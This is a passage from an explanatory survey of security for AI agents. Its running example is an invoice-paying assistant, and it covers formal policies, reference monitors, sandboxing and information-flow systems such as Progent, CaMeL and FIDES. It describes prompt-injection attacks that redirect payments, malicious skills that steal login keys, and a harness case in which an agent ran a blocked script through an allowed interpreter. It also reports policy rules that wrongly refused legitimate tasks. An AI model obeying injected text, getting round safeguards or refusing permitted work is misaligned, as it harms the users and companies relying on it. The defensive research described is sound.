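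- *Approval* should mean a record that only a manager can create. If the program accepted the model's own claim that the manager had agreed, a false claim would be enough to get around R2. NOMOS therefore takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

The rule can then be written in logic. FORGE uses Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. In simplified FORGE style, R2 might look like this:

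```
PaidToday(s, total) :-
    Supplier(s),
    total = sum x : { CompletedToday(_, s, x) }.

Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "pay_supplier"),
    s = tool_arg(a, "supplier_id"),
    PaidToday(s, total),
    total + tool_arg(a, "amount") > 5000,
    not ManagerApproved(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The first rule adds up the day's completed payments to supplier `s`. The second denies action `a` if it is a payment that would take the total above €5,000 and no manager has approved it. In the morning, Halden's total is 0, so a €4,000 payment stays below the limit. In the afternoon, the total is €4,000 and a second €4,000 payment would bring it to €8,000, so FORGE blocks the payment and gives the agent the reason.

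The underscore in `CompletedToday` stands for a payment number. Datalog stores facts as a set, so without that number it would treat two €2,000 payments to Halden as one fact. The policy would then allow a third, because the computed total would be €4,000 instead of €6,000. Datalog also has no built-in notion of time, so another rule has to use timestamps to determine which payments count as today's.

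Next, someone has to check the rules for conflicts and gaps. The rule above has a gap. If a supplier is missing from the `Supplier` list, the program computes no total and `Deny` can't apply. A system that allows whatever it doesn't deny would make the payment. The company could fix this by adding a rule that denies payments to unlisted suppliers.

An SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, can find some gaps automatically. Suppose a translator had mistakenly turned R2 into a limit on each payment. The company could use the solver to find a case in which total + x > 5,000, x ≤ 5,000 and no manager has approved. The solver might return total = 4,000 and x = 4,000, a case the mistaken rule would miss.

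*MANTRA* (2026) describes a similar method that uses the Z3 solver to look for contradictions between a set of compliance checks and a model of how the tools behave. If the solver finds one, it returns a sequence of tool calls that shows the conflict. Winston and colleagues also use a solver while the agent is working. In the system Yu and colleagues describe, a language model helps translate the policy into constraints under human guidance, and a solver then checks every tool call against them.

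A solver can only compare one formal statement with another. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification from the policy, then a checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. If the model misread an English sentence in the policy, the proof will still hold and the program will enforce the misreading.

The last step, testing on cases, is therefore essential. For R2, the cases should include a total of exactly €5,000, payments on either side of midnight, an approved payment, and two €4,000 payments requested at the same moment. The rule above could fail the last of these because it counts only completed payments, and the first payment may still be in progress when the program checks the second.

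### How translation goes wrong

NOMOS automates most of these steps. A language model reads each clause of a policy, picks a condition from a fixed list, and identifies the tools the condition applies to. It does this five times. Ordinary code then checks the candidate rules for structural defects, discards those that appear in only a minority of the attempts, and merges duplicates.

| | Airline | Retail |
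|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | 79 | 53 |
| With structural defects | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Enforced in the end | 10 | 5 |
| Record-changing calls that broke a rule, without NOMOS | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| With NOMOS | 2.6% | 6.9% |

Several defects would have made the agent useless. The model turned a clause telling the agent to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Another rule required the customer's approval to check a flight's status. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of candidate rules, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made fewer such mistakes, but one of its rules would have refused every call.

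A rule can also be well formed but mean the wrong thing. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. The rule passed every structural check. NOMOS detected the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

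Replaying old conversations exposes a faulty rule only if they include cases that the rule gets wrong. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy five times, then revised each translation until it agreed with a language-model judge on every decision in the recorded runs. On three new tasks, agents using these translations succeeded in 67% to 100% of trials, compared with 100% under a hand-written policy. In seven of the eight failures, the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation because they required either a reason for it or a confirmation in the customer's latest message. Their main defect was requiring a valid reason for every cancellation, when the airline required one only if the customer was relying on travel insurance. The recordings contained only three cancellations, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, so even a rule banning every cancellation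 would have matched its decisions on them.

The rules used to measure compliance can contain the same mistake as the rules being tested. NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy permits. The researchers' hand-written scoring rules contained the same error, so the researchers counted these wrongful refusals as correct. They found the error only when a separate model reviewed the refusals and they checked its objections against the transcripts.

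These cases support the main objection to formal policies, that a wrong rule protects nobody, even when it is enforced perfectly. Palumbo and colleagues accept that FORGE will permit a harmful action if the policy does. Their guarantee assumes that the policy reflects what the user intended, that FORGE intercepts every relevant action, and that its records of events are accurate.

Even so, a formal rule has an advantage over a sentence in a prompt, because people can read, test and correct it before the agent starts work, and it gives the same answer however persuasively an attacker writes. Rules that are too loose are harder to find than rules that are too strict. A clerk will complain if a strict rule stops the assistant from paying a bill, but a missing rule prompts no such complaint. In 8 of 288 attacked banking scenarios, NOMOS let an agent make a payment that an injection had prompted,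 because the written policy allowed payments to people the account holder had paid before. NOMOS enforced the policy correctly, but the account holder still lost money.

### Policies written for a single task

Fixed rules suit the invoice assistant because its job is narrow. A general-purpose assistant is harder to constrain because it should send money when the user asks it to refund someone, but not when the user asks only for a summary of the inbox. In *Contextual agent security* (2025), Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian proposed Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request and a separate program enforces it.

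*Sapien* extends this idea to tasks with several steps. Its policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a simplified policy could be:

```
list_transactions@t . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sender_in_t),
                                 amount=PREDICATE(amount_in_t))
```

The dot means "then", and `@t` stores the list of transactions under the name `t`. The agent must read the transactions before it can send money, and it may pay only a recent sender listed in them, and only the right amount. A simple list of allowed tools would permit any payment to anyone.

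The model that writes the policy never sees untrusted data, because it might follow injected instructions. The program that enforces the policy does have to read that data to check the recipient against the transaction list. This is safer because a malicious transaction note can change the values that go into a check but can't rewrite the check itself.

Some requests make this separation hard to maintain. If the user asks the agent to complete everything on a to-do list, the policy writer can't know in advance what the list contains. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. If the list's contents then shape the new part of the policy, anyone who can edit the list has some influence over what the agent may do.

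Across four models, agents using Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unconstrained ones. The researchers also checked whether each policy left any way to carry out the attack, assuming the attacker had complete control of the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo and 62–85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks.

A policy written from a request can't contain what the user left out. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, which also generates rules for each task, on AgentDojo's banking scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of the attacked scenarios, compared with 46.5% for an undefended agent. Twelve of the sixteen successes came from two requests in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the account. The researchers' own system, NOMOS, blocked every payment to the attacker's account because its fixed rules allowed payments only to people the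 user had named or paid before. Those rules also made it refuse to pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and revised them after seeing how they affected ordinary tasks, so the comparison somewhat favours NOMOS.

A policy for a single task also can't replace the company's own rules. Sapien trusts the user's request, so if the clerk asks for a €7,000 payment, its policy will allow it. The company would still need R2 to limit what any clerk can request.

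### What enforcement costs

Blocking a call can help an agent finish its task. On τ²-bench, a forbidden cancellation usually fails the task, so an agent that is blocked and then corrects itself scores higher. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks, though Gemini's airline score fell slightly. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier version of FORGE, then called PCAS, raised success from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks, but the gain across the full benchmark is a better guide to what a company could expect.

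Task completion fell more on AgentDojo. Combining FORGE with a prompt that repeats the user's request cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% of attacked runs, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Some of the remaining attacks only required the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE could not block because it checked only tool calls.

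*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much enforcement hindered 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks. Under the strictest setting, the operating system limited which sites the agents could reach, made most of the disk read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so the experiment shows how agents cope with unexpected enforcement, not how often they break rules they know.

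Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the agents firmly. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the restrictions, which could account for up to 7.9 points of each agent's drop.

The additional failures came mostly from agents that ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution, and seldom from agents that stopped early. FORGE, by contrast, gives an agent an explanation of which rule it broke and often what to do next. Agents completed the task in 76% of the airline trials and 82% of the retail trials in which FORGE blocked a call. The tasks and restrictions differ too much to attribute the difference in results to the explanations, but the explanations are easy to provide.

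## Checking every action outside the model

A rule that a program can test protects people only if a program tests it on every action. If the company put a checking program between the invoice assistant's harness and the bank, and the agent had no way around it, R1 would hold no matter what account number the model produced.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. The idea comes from a 1972 study of military computers that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. He set three requirements:

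- The system must invoke the monitor on every access.
- Nobody may be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

All three requirements are easy to break by accident. Suppose the assistant can also run commands on a company computer that holds the bank's login key. The model could then output a command that pays an attacker without calling the payment tool, and a monitor on that tool would never run. An assistant that can edit the supplier register could tamper with the check without touching the monitor's code, by changing the account on file and then making a payment that passes R1. The size requirement, like Clark and Wilson's demand for certified procedures, favours a short, ordinary program over a language model.

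Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out principles for what such a mechanism should allow. Least privilege gives each program only the access its job requires. Default denial, which they called "fail-safe defaults", refuses anything that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people notice a wrongful refusal sooner than a missing prohibition. The gap for unlisted suppliers in the formal version of R2 is an example of a missing prohibition.

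### The confused deputy

An ordinary permission check at the bank would not stop a manipulated assistant, because the bank would see a request from the company's own assistant, which is allowed to make payments.

Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story from the computer company Tymshare, where a compiler had permission to write to a system directory so it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

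The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and it used the authority one had given it to carry out the other's request. An AI agent is in the same position, because it has the company's authority to make payments and reads text from people who don't have that authority. The agent is arguably easier to confuse, since the compiler at least had a separate field for the file name.

Hardy proposed passing the right to use a file together with its name. The user would give the compiler a file along with the user's own permission to write to it, and the compiler would use that permission instead of its own. Similarly, the clerk's request to the invoice assistant could include permission to pay Halden once, at the account on file. The assistant would have no general payment authority for a stranger to exploit.

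### One payment through the monitor

Suppose an attacker hides a line in an email saying that Halden has changed banks, and the model outputs a tool call to pay €1,840 to the attacker's account.

1. *Intercept.* The harness sends the call to the monitor. Only the monitor holds the key that the bank accepts, so a call that goes elsewhere moves no money.
2. *Parse.* The monitor reads the tool's name, the supplier number, the account and the amount. It rejects a call with missing or malformed arguments, since "1.840" could mean €1,840 or less than €2.
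3. *Fetch trusted records.* It looks up Halden's account in the supplier register, the day's payments to Halden, and any approval from a manager. It ignores the model's claims about all three.
4. *Decide.* The account in the call differs from the one on file, so R1 fails.
5. *Execute or refuse.* The monitor refuses and returns the reason to the agent. If the call had passed, the monitor would have sent the bank the same values it had just checked.

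To stop two simultaneous payments from both passing R2, the monitor can record the first as pending before it considers the second.

The monitor can block the call without recognising the email as an attack. It would block the same call if the model had misread a digit.

### Progent: a list of permitted calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor of this kind with its own policy language. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. In simplified notation, two rules for the clerk's request might be:

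```
forbid pay_supplier when { supplier_id == "HALDEN"
                           and not account == HALDEN_ACCOUNT }
allow  pay_supplier when { supplier_id == "HALDEN" }
```

Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before the rules that allow one, and blocks the call if no rule matches. When it blocks a call, it can end the run, leave the decision to the user, or, by default, send the agent an error message with the reason.

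The conditions refer only to the current call's arguments, so no single rule can add up a day's payments for R2. But Progent can change its policy during a task. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any untrusted text arrives, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. For example, once the assistant has read the purchase order, an update could restrict the payment to €1,840.

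Updates are risky because the model proposing them reads the same emails as the agent. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver to look for any call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If the solver finds none, Progent applies the update automatically; otherwise, the update needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set of permitted calls cannot grow unless someone approves the expansion. An attacker might still influence how the set shrinks. For example, a false invoice for €4,900 could lead to an update that permits exactly that amount.

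A company can also add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and if they explicitly allow a call, it doesn't check the task's own policy. R1 should therefore be a prohibition. If the company instead wrote "allow payments to accounts on file", the assistant could pay any supplier on file even when its task was only to summarise the inbox.

Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% of attacked runs, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and the agent remained about as useful. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

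These figures don't test monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by setting Progent to approve every expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could make the update mechanism relax the policy. The solver protects against this only if the reviewer refuses the expansion. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewers had fairly little to read on these tasks.

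The way Progent is installed can also undermine Anderson's first requirement. Users can run it as a proxy, a program that relays traffic between an agent and its external tools, without changing the agent's code. The proxy never receives calls to tools built into the agent, so it can't check them. Developers who add Progent to the agent itself can check calls to both built-in and external tools.

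### ActGov: limiting what the model decides

Some rules depend on facts that are hard to determine from a tool call, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an email. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model supply these facts but not decide whether to allow the action.

ActGov turns each proposed tool call into a short record whose fields have fixed sets of possible values. Ordinary code fills in what it can, such as whether the tool sends something outside the company. A model fills in the fields that require reading, choosing from a predefined list. Other fields combine these values with "and", "or" and "not". Fixed rules then allow or deny the call. A rule might deny any payment whose account number comes from untrusted content.

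This reduces an attacker's opportunities but doesn't eliminate them, because the model that fills in the record processes text the attacker may have influenced. If the model wrongly labels the attacker's account as supplied by the user, the rules will operate on that false label.

A language model also drafts ActGov's rules before deployment, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and successful attacks. The Z3 solver searches for any record on which the draft would violate required safety conditions, and administrators review the result. Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent using four agent models, and the table gives the range across them.

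| | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacked runs that succeeded | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacked runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65–88% | 3.1–6.9% | 47–77% | 3.6–11.1% |
| Progent | 39–82% | 0–0.8% | 3–22% | 1.1–2.9% |
| ActGov | 61–76% | 0% | 43–67% | 0.4–0.7% |

Most of these attacks failed even without a defence, so the main difference is in how many legitimate tasks the agent completes. In AgentDyn, agents often have to learn from outside documents whom to contact or which resource to use, and a narrow list of permitted calls blocks much of that work. Progent stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDyn, but it also stopped most of the legitimate tasks.

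The comparison favours ActGov because its rules went through ten rounds of refinement and human review on half of each benchmark's task-attack pairs, and some of the same user tasks could appear in the test half. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks that one model completed dropped from 60% to 10%. A company would have to develop rules on its own tasks before it could expect results like those in the table.

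### CoDA: enforcing a policy during generation

Progent and ActGov check a tool call after the model has written it. CoDA, the system presented in *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), prevents the model from producing a forbidden call. It works with diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of noise and refine the whole text over many steps, whereas most language models write from left to right.

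At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could fill each position. CoDA takes the likeliest text so far, finds the tool name and sensitive arguments in it, and replaces the probabilities there with the closest ones that the policy permits. If x(v) is the model's probability for token v, and S is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

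y(v) = x(v) / Σ x(u), summing over every u in S, if v is in S, and y(v) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy permits only Alice and Bob as recipients of a message, but the model gives "Eve" a probability of 0.7, "Alice" 0.2 and "Bob" 0.1. CoDA sets Eve's probability to zero and rescales the others to about 0.67 and 0.33. Names often span several tokens, so CoDA checks the tokens against a tree of complete permitted values to keep the model from joining half of one permitted name to half of another.

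With policies that people had revised and checked, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against either of two diffusion models, even when an attacking program had 100 attempts per scenario and rewrote its injection after each failure. When language models wrote the policies unaided, the same program succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in no scenarios from the other three areas. The enforcement was identical, so the difference came from the policies.

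CoDA needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which a company that rents its model over the internet usually lacks. It could also alter a bad call that a monitor would refuse, for example by turning a payment to the attacker's account into a payment to Halden's real account, even if the company owed Halden nothing. Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still influence which of the allowed actions an agent takes.

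### When the tool itself is hostile

A monitor checks the request sent to a tool, but the tool's code determines what happens next. Suppose the company installs a free skill that converts PDF invoices to text but also copies the bank's login key to a stranger. The monitor would allow a call to convert one file, because nothing in the call shows that the skill will also copy the key.

Qu and colleagues report that the malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign posed as wallet, trading and productivity tools. Once installed, they could steal browser data, stored passwords, remote-login keys and documents. Qu and colleagues also cite an audit by Liu and colleagues that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 agent skills. A skill written without malicious intent can still contain a weakness that an attacker could exploit, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the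 skills were malicious.

One response is to vet tools before the agent may use them. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how much evidence this takes. They collected eight harmless tools and made eight malicious variants of real ones, each keeping the original's description and outward function. ToolGuardian gathers evidence in four stages, then applies logical rules to determine whether to reject the tool.

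| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Also its requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Also its effects in a trial run | 6 | 0 |
| Also its source code | 7 | 2 |

Descriptions were useless here, as expected, because the malicious tools had kept their original ones. A trial run reveals more, but only about the code that runs. Reading the source can reveal behaviour that waits for a particular trigger, but it also flags powerful functions that have legitimate uses. One of the harmless tools that ToolGuardian rejected at the last stage was for system administration, which can legitimately involve running other programs and capturing the screen.

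Sixteen tools are too few to estimate an error rate. ToolGuardian also never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, so someone would have had to sort out permissions even when its decisions were correct.

ToolGuardian checks tools again during use, because two acceptable actions can be dangerous in combination, such as reading private files and then contacting an outside server. It judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios and the rules together. The result therefore shows that the rules work as intended on known cases but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

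### Sandboxes, network limits and secrets

Vetting will miss some hostile tools, so a company also needs to limit what a tool can do once it runs. A sandbox is an environment where the operating system blocks access to most files, programs and network connections. The PDF skill needs only to read one invoice and return text. If its sandbox permits nothing else, code that tries to open the company's key file or contact an outside server will fail.

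Limits enforced by the operating system also protect against an agent that writes its own programs. A monitor can check the arguments of a payment call fairly easily, but a call that runs fifty lines of new code is harder to check because the code could do almost anything. The operating system can block a forbidden file or connection no matter which line of code tries to open it.

Network limits matter most for preventing data theft, since a program that reads a secret still has to send it somewhere. Among the defences for OpenClaw, NemoClaw restricts outgoing connections by policy, and IronClaw lets tools contact only listed addresses. IronClaw also protects login keys at the boundary between the tool and the host system. In this kind of design, the tool passes its request to the host, which checks the destination, then adds the key and sends the request. The tool and the model never receive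 the key, so they can't be tricked into revealing it.

Qu and colleagues point out that a sandbox can't prevent harm within the permissions it grants. For example, the PDF skill could return the invoice with a different bank account. No sandbox would catch that change, but R1 would, because the monitor takes the account from the company's own register. Configured limits can also fail. Qu and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Snyk in which OpenClaw did not enforce its configured boundaries while running.

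### How shipped safeguards perform

Most research prototypes never reach users, so Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, examined the safeguards in coding agents that people already use. They looked for ten mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and missing in 83, but they could not tell in the other 112. In 109 of the 205, the user has to switch the mechanism on. For closed-source products, public evidence left more than half the combinations unresolved, so a buyer often can't find out what protection such a product has.

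They then ran 2,500 trials on six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all using the same model, GLM-5.2. Every task had a legitimate goal, but its environment contained malicious material. Separate programs checked the work and the effects of the attack. For each kind of check, the table shows the share that came back positive with a mechanism off and on.

| Mechanism | Attack effects, off → on | Task requirements met, off → on |
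|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Distrust of the project's own settings | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
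| Filter for injected instructions (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Network isolation nearly eliminated the attacks it faced, but it also broke tasks that needed the network. In one task, the agent had to download a software package whose installation also sent data to the attacker. Blocking the connection prevented both the download and the data transfer. A rule that permitted only the official package source might have kept the task possible, if the product supported such a rule.

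The table can't rank forbidden-command lists against permitted-command lists, because the two faced different tasks and attacks. The apparent advantage of the forbidden-command lists is therefore not evidence against Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for default denial. A list of forbidden commands does well when the attack uses a command on the list. The permitted-command lists failed in some runs because they allowed a general-purpose program that could run other programs. In one case the harness refused to run a malicious script directly, and the agent then ran it through an interpreter that the list allowed. The harness failed Anderson's first requirement because it checked one route to the action and left another open.

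Mechanisms with the same name also differed greatly in effectiveness between products. Limits on file locations cut attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. A company can't infer much from a feature list without testing its own configuration. All these results come from a single model, and another might try more or fewer workarounds.

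Many harnesses ask for approval before certain actions but offer a setting that skips this safeguard. Turning on that setting caused the largest change, raising the share of attack effects from 29.2% to 95.6%. It also raised the share of task requirements met from 77.1% to 95.4%, which gives users a strong practical reason to choose it despite the danger.

*Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) describes recurring failures that the team found by attacking the company's own AI applications. Some applications ran model-written code without isolating it. Others gave people too much access to read or add documents, or displayed links and images from a model's output, which is how data could escape in EchoLeak. Long-established security measures would prevent much of this without a better model.

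### Permitted calls made for bad reasons

Suppose the company lets the assistant choose among three approved paper suppliers. One supplier falsely praises its own reliability in its quote, and the assistant orders from it at a higher price. Every rule allows the order, because the supplier is on the list, the account matches and the amount is below €5,000.

Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope because the attacker uses only the privileges the task requires. They also exclude attacks on an agent's text output. If the assistant writes a misleading summary of the quotes and a manager places the order, the assistant has made no forbidden tool call.

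A measurable rule, such as a cap on the price per pallet, would leave the assistant less to decide. But if the company wants the assistant to weigh quality against price, the order will contain the same supplier number and amount whether the assistant compared the quotes fairly or believed the boast.

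## Tracking where data came from

The monitor can test R1 against the supplier register, but to test R3 it needs a record of which documents influenced an email. Information-flow control provides this by labelling each piece of data with its origin and sensitivity and carrying the labels along as the agent works. It also restricts what labelled data may influence.

### Noninterference

The strictest form of this aim is noninterference, which goes back to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). A system has it if changing the untrusted inputs never changes the protected outputs. Write t for the trusted inputs, u for the untrusted ones and P(t, u) for the protected outputs. Then noninterference requires

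P(t, u) = P(t, u′) for every t, u and u′.

For the invoice assistant, t is the clerk's request and the company's records, u is the mail from outside, and P is the list of payments. Under noninterference, the assistant would make the same payments whatever arrived by email. This would block every theft attempted by email, but it would also stop the assistant from handling legitimate invoices, since it would have to make the same payments whether or not an invoice for €1,840 arrived.

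For secrets, the definition is reversed, so changing a rival's quote must not change anything Halden can see. This forbids indirect leaks as well as copying. If the assistant asks Halden for a discount only when a rival is cheaper, Halden learns something about the rival's price even though the message contains no figure. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, and a copied figure an explicit flow.

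Practical systems therefore either aim for something weaker or allow exceptions that someone has written down and checked.

### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every item two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two items, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

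- Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted.
- Only people who may read both items may read the result.

Suppose the purchasing staff and Halden may read Halden's quote, while the purchasing staff and Norvik, a rival, may read Norvik's. The assistant makes a table comparing the two quotes. The table's permitted readers are those allowed to read both, {staff, Halden} ∩ {staff, Norvik} = {staff}. If the assistant then tries to email part of the table to Halden, the software can check R3 automatically and block the email because Halden isn't on the list.

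Labels are easy to carry through ordinary code, where software can track which numbers went into a total. A language model mixes everything in its input, so no one can reliably trace a word of its output to particular sentences. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the combined label of the whole input. Once the model has read one outside email, all its later tool calls count as untrusted. Biba's low-water-mark policy works similarly, lowering a program's integrity level to that of the least trusted data it has read.

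This spread of restrictive labels is called label creep, and it can prevent an agent from completing most of its tasks. Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to a simple GPT-4o agent and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks. The agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program.

### Endorsement

Two kinds of controlled exception, declassification and endorsement, make labels more usable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines declassification as permitting a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement as letting selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

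The company could endorse an invoice amount by matching it against the purchase order. A short program, `match_order`, takes the order number and amount from Halden's email and looks for an open Halden order with that number. If the amount in the email equals the amount on the order, the program returns it as trusted. Otherwise it stops. A forged invoice with the correct details of a real order can still trigger a payment earlier than the company wanted, but it can't change the amount paid.

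Endorsement can also rely on limiting the possible answers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an email, sorts it into one of a few fixed categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. With n categories, the sender can pass at most log₂ n bits of information into the trusted part of the system, so eight categories allow three bits. The sender can make the agent choose the wrong category but can't write the subject line. Limiting the information doesn't necessarily limit the damage, since a one-bit answer to "is this invoice valid?" could release €4,900.

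### CaMeL: a planner that never reads the mail

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides an agent between two models. CaMeL has four parts:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
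2. The quarantined model reads untrusted text when the program asks it to. It has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
3. The interpreter runs the program. For every value, it records the sources, the permitted readers and the other values it depends on.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a function that examines the arguments and their labels and either allows or denies the call.

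If the clerk asks the assistant to pay Halden's latest invoice, the planning model might write this:

```
email   = find_email("latest Halden invoice")
invoice = quarantined_model("order number and amount?", email)
amount  = match_order("HALDEN", invoice)
account = supplier_account("HALDEN")
pay_supplier("HALDEN", account, amount)
```

Suppose a hidden line in the email gives a new bank account for Halden. The line can't affect the planning model, which wrote the program before the interpreter opened the mailbox. The quarantined model reads the line and may treat it as true, but the program requests only an order number and an amount from that model.

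The planning model might have mistakenly written a plan that also extracted the account from the email and passed it to the payment tool. The interpreter would label the account as coming from an email, and the call would fail because the company's payment policy allows payments only to accounts from the supplier register. The policy also requires that `match_order` has endorsed the amount.

The register lookup is safe because "HALDEN" came from the clerk's request. If the program had looked up a supplier named in the email, it would have returned a real account, but one the sender had chosen. The interpreter would have labelled that account as dependent on the email, even though the number came from the company's records.

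In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain why CaMeL needs the labels as well as the two models. Separating the models protects the choice of tool calls, but an attacker can still tamper with the data that goes into a correctly chosen call.

### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original evaluation of CaMeL on AgentDojo found a comparatively modest loss of completed tasks. Later tests with the policies on were less favourable. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two recent models. It completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with the policies off, and 37.5% with either model when they were on. The test was small, and the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, but CaMeL lost nearly half its completed tasks with both models.

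The policies also had few attacks left to stop. Attacks succeeded in five of 622 runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with them on. AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make an agent take an extra action, which separating the models already prevents. An attacker who knew the invoice assistant's program would target the values instead, for example by putting a false account in the email, and the company would then depend on its policies to stop the attack.

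Some of the drawbacks arise because the planning model has to write code for tool results it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure. The original CaMeL work and a later paper by Peters-Gill and colleagues both had to add a full description of each tool's output format before the planning model performed reasonably. A company would have to do the same for its own tools.

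### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time and react to what it learns. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with labels on its fields. An email's timestamp might be trusted and its body untrusted.
2. If a field would make the planner's own label stricter, FIDES stores the content and shows the planner only a name, such as `#email_0.body`.
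3. The planner can use the name as an argument in a later call. FIDES puts the content back just before the call, with its label attached.
4. If the planner needs something from the hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model. The answer goes into another named store.
5. The planner may open a store, but its own label then changes to match the contents.

For example, if the supplier register showed that Halden's account was frozen, the planner could write to the clerk instead of paying. A CaMeL program could do that only if the planning model had written a step for that case into the program beforehand.

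FIDES applies two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The first rule can apply to only some of an action's arguments. For instance, the recipient of a message might have to come from trusted data, while its text could draw on a web search.

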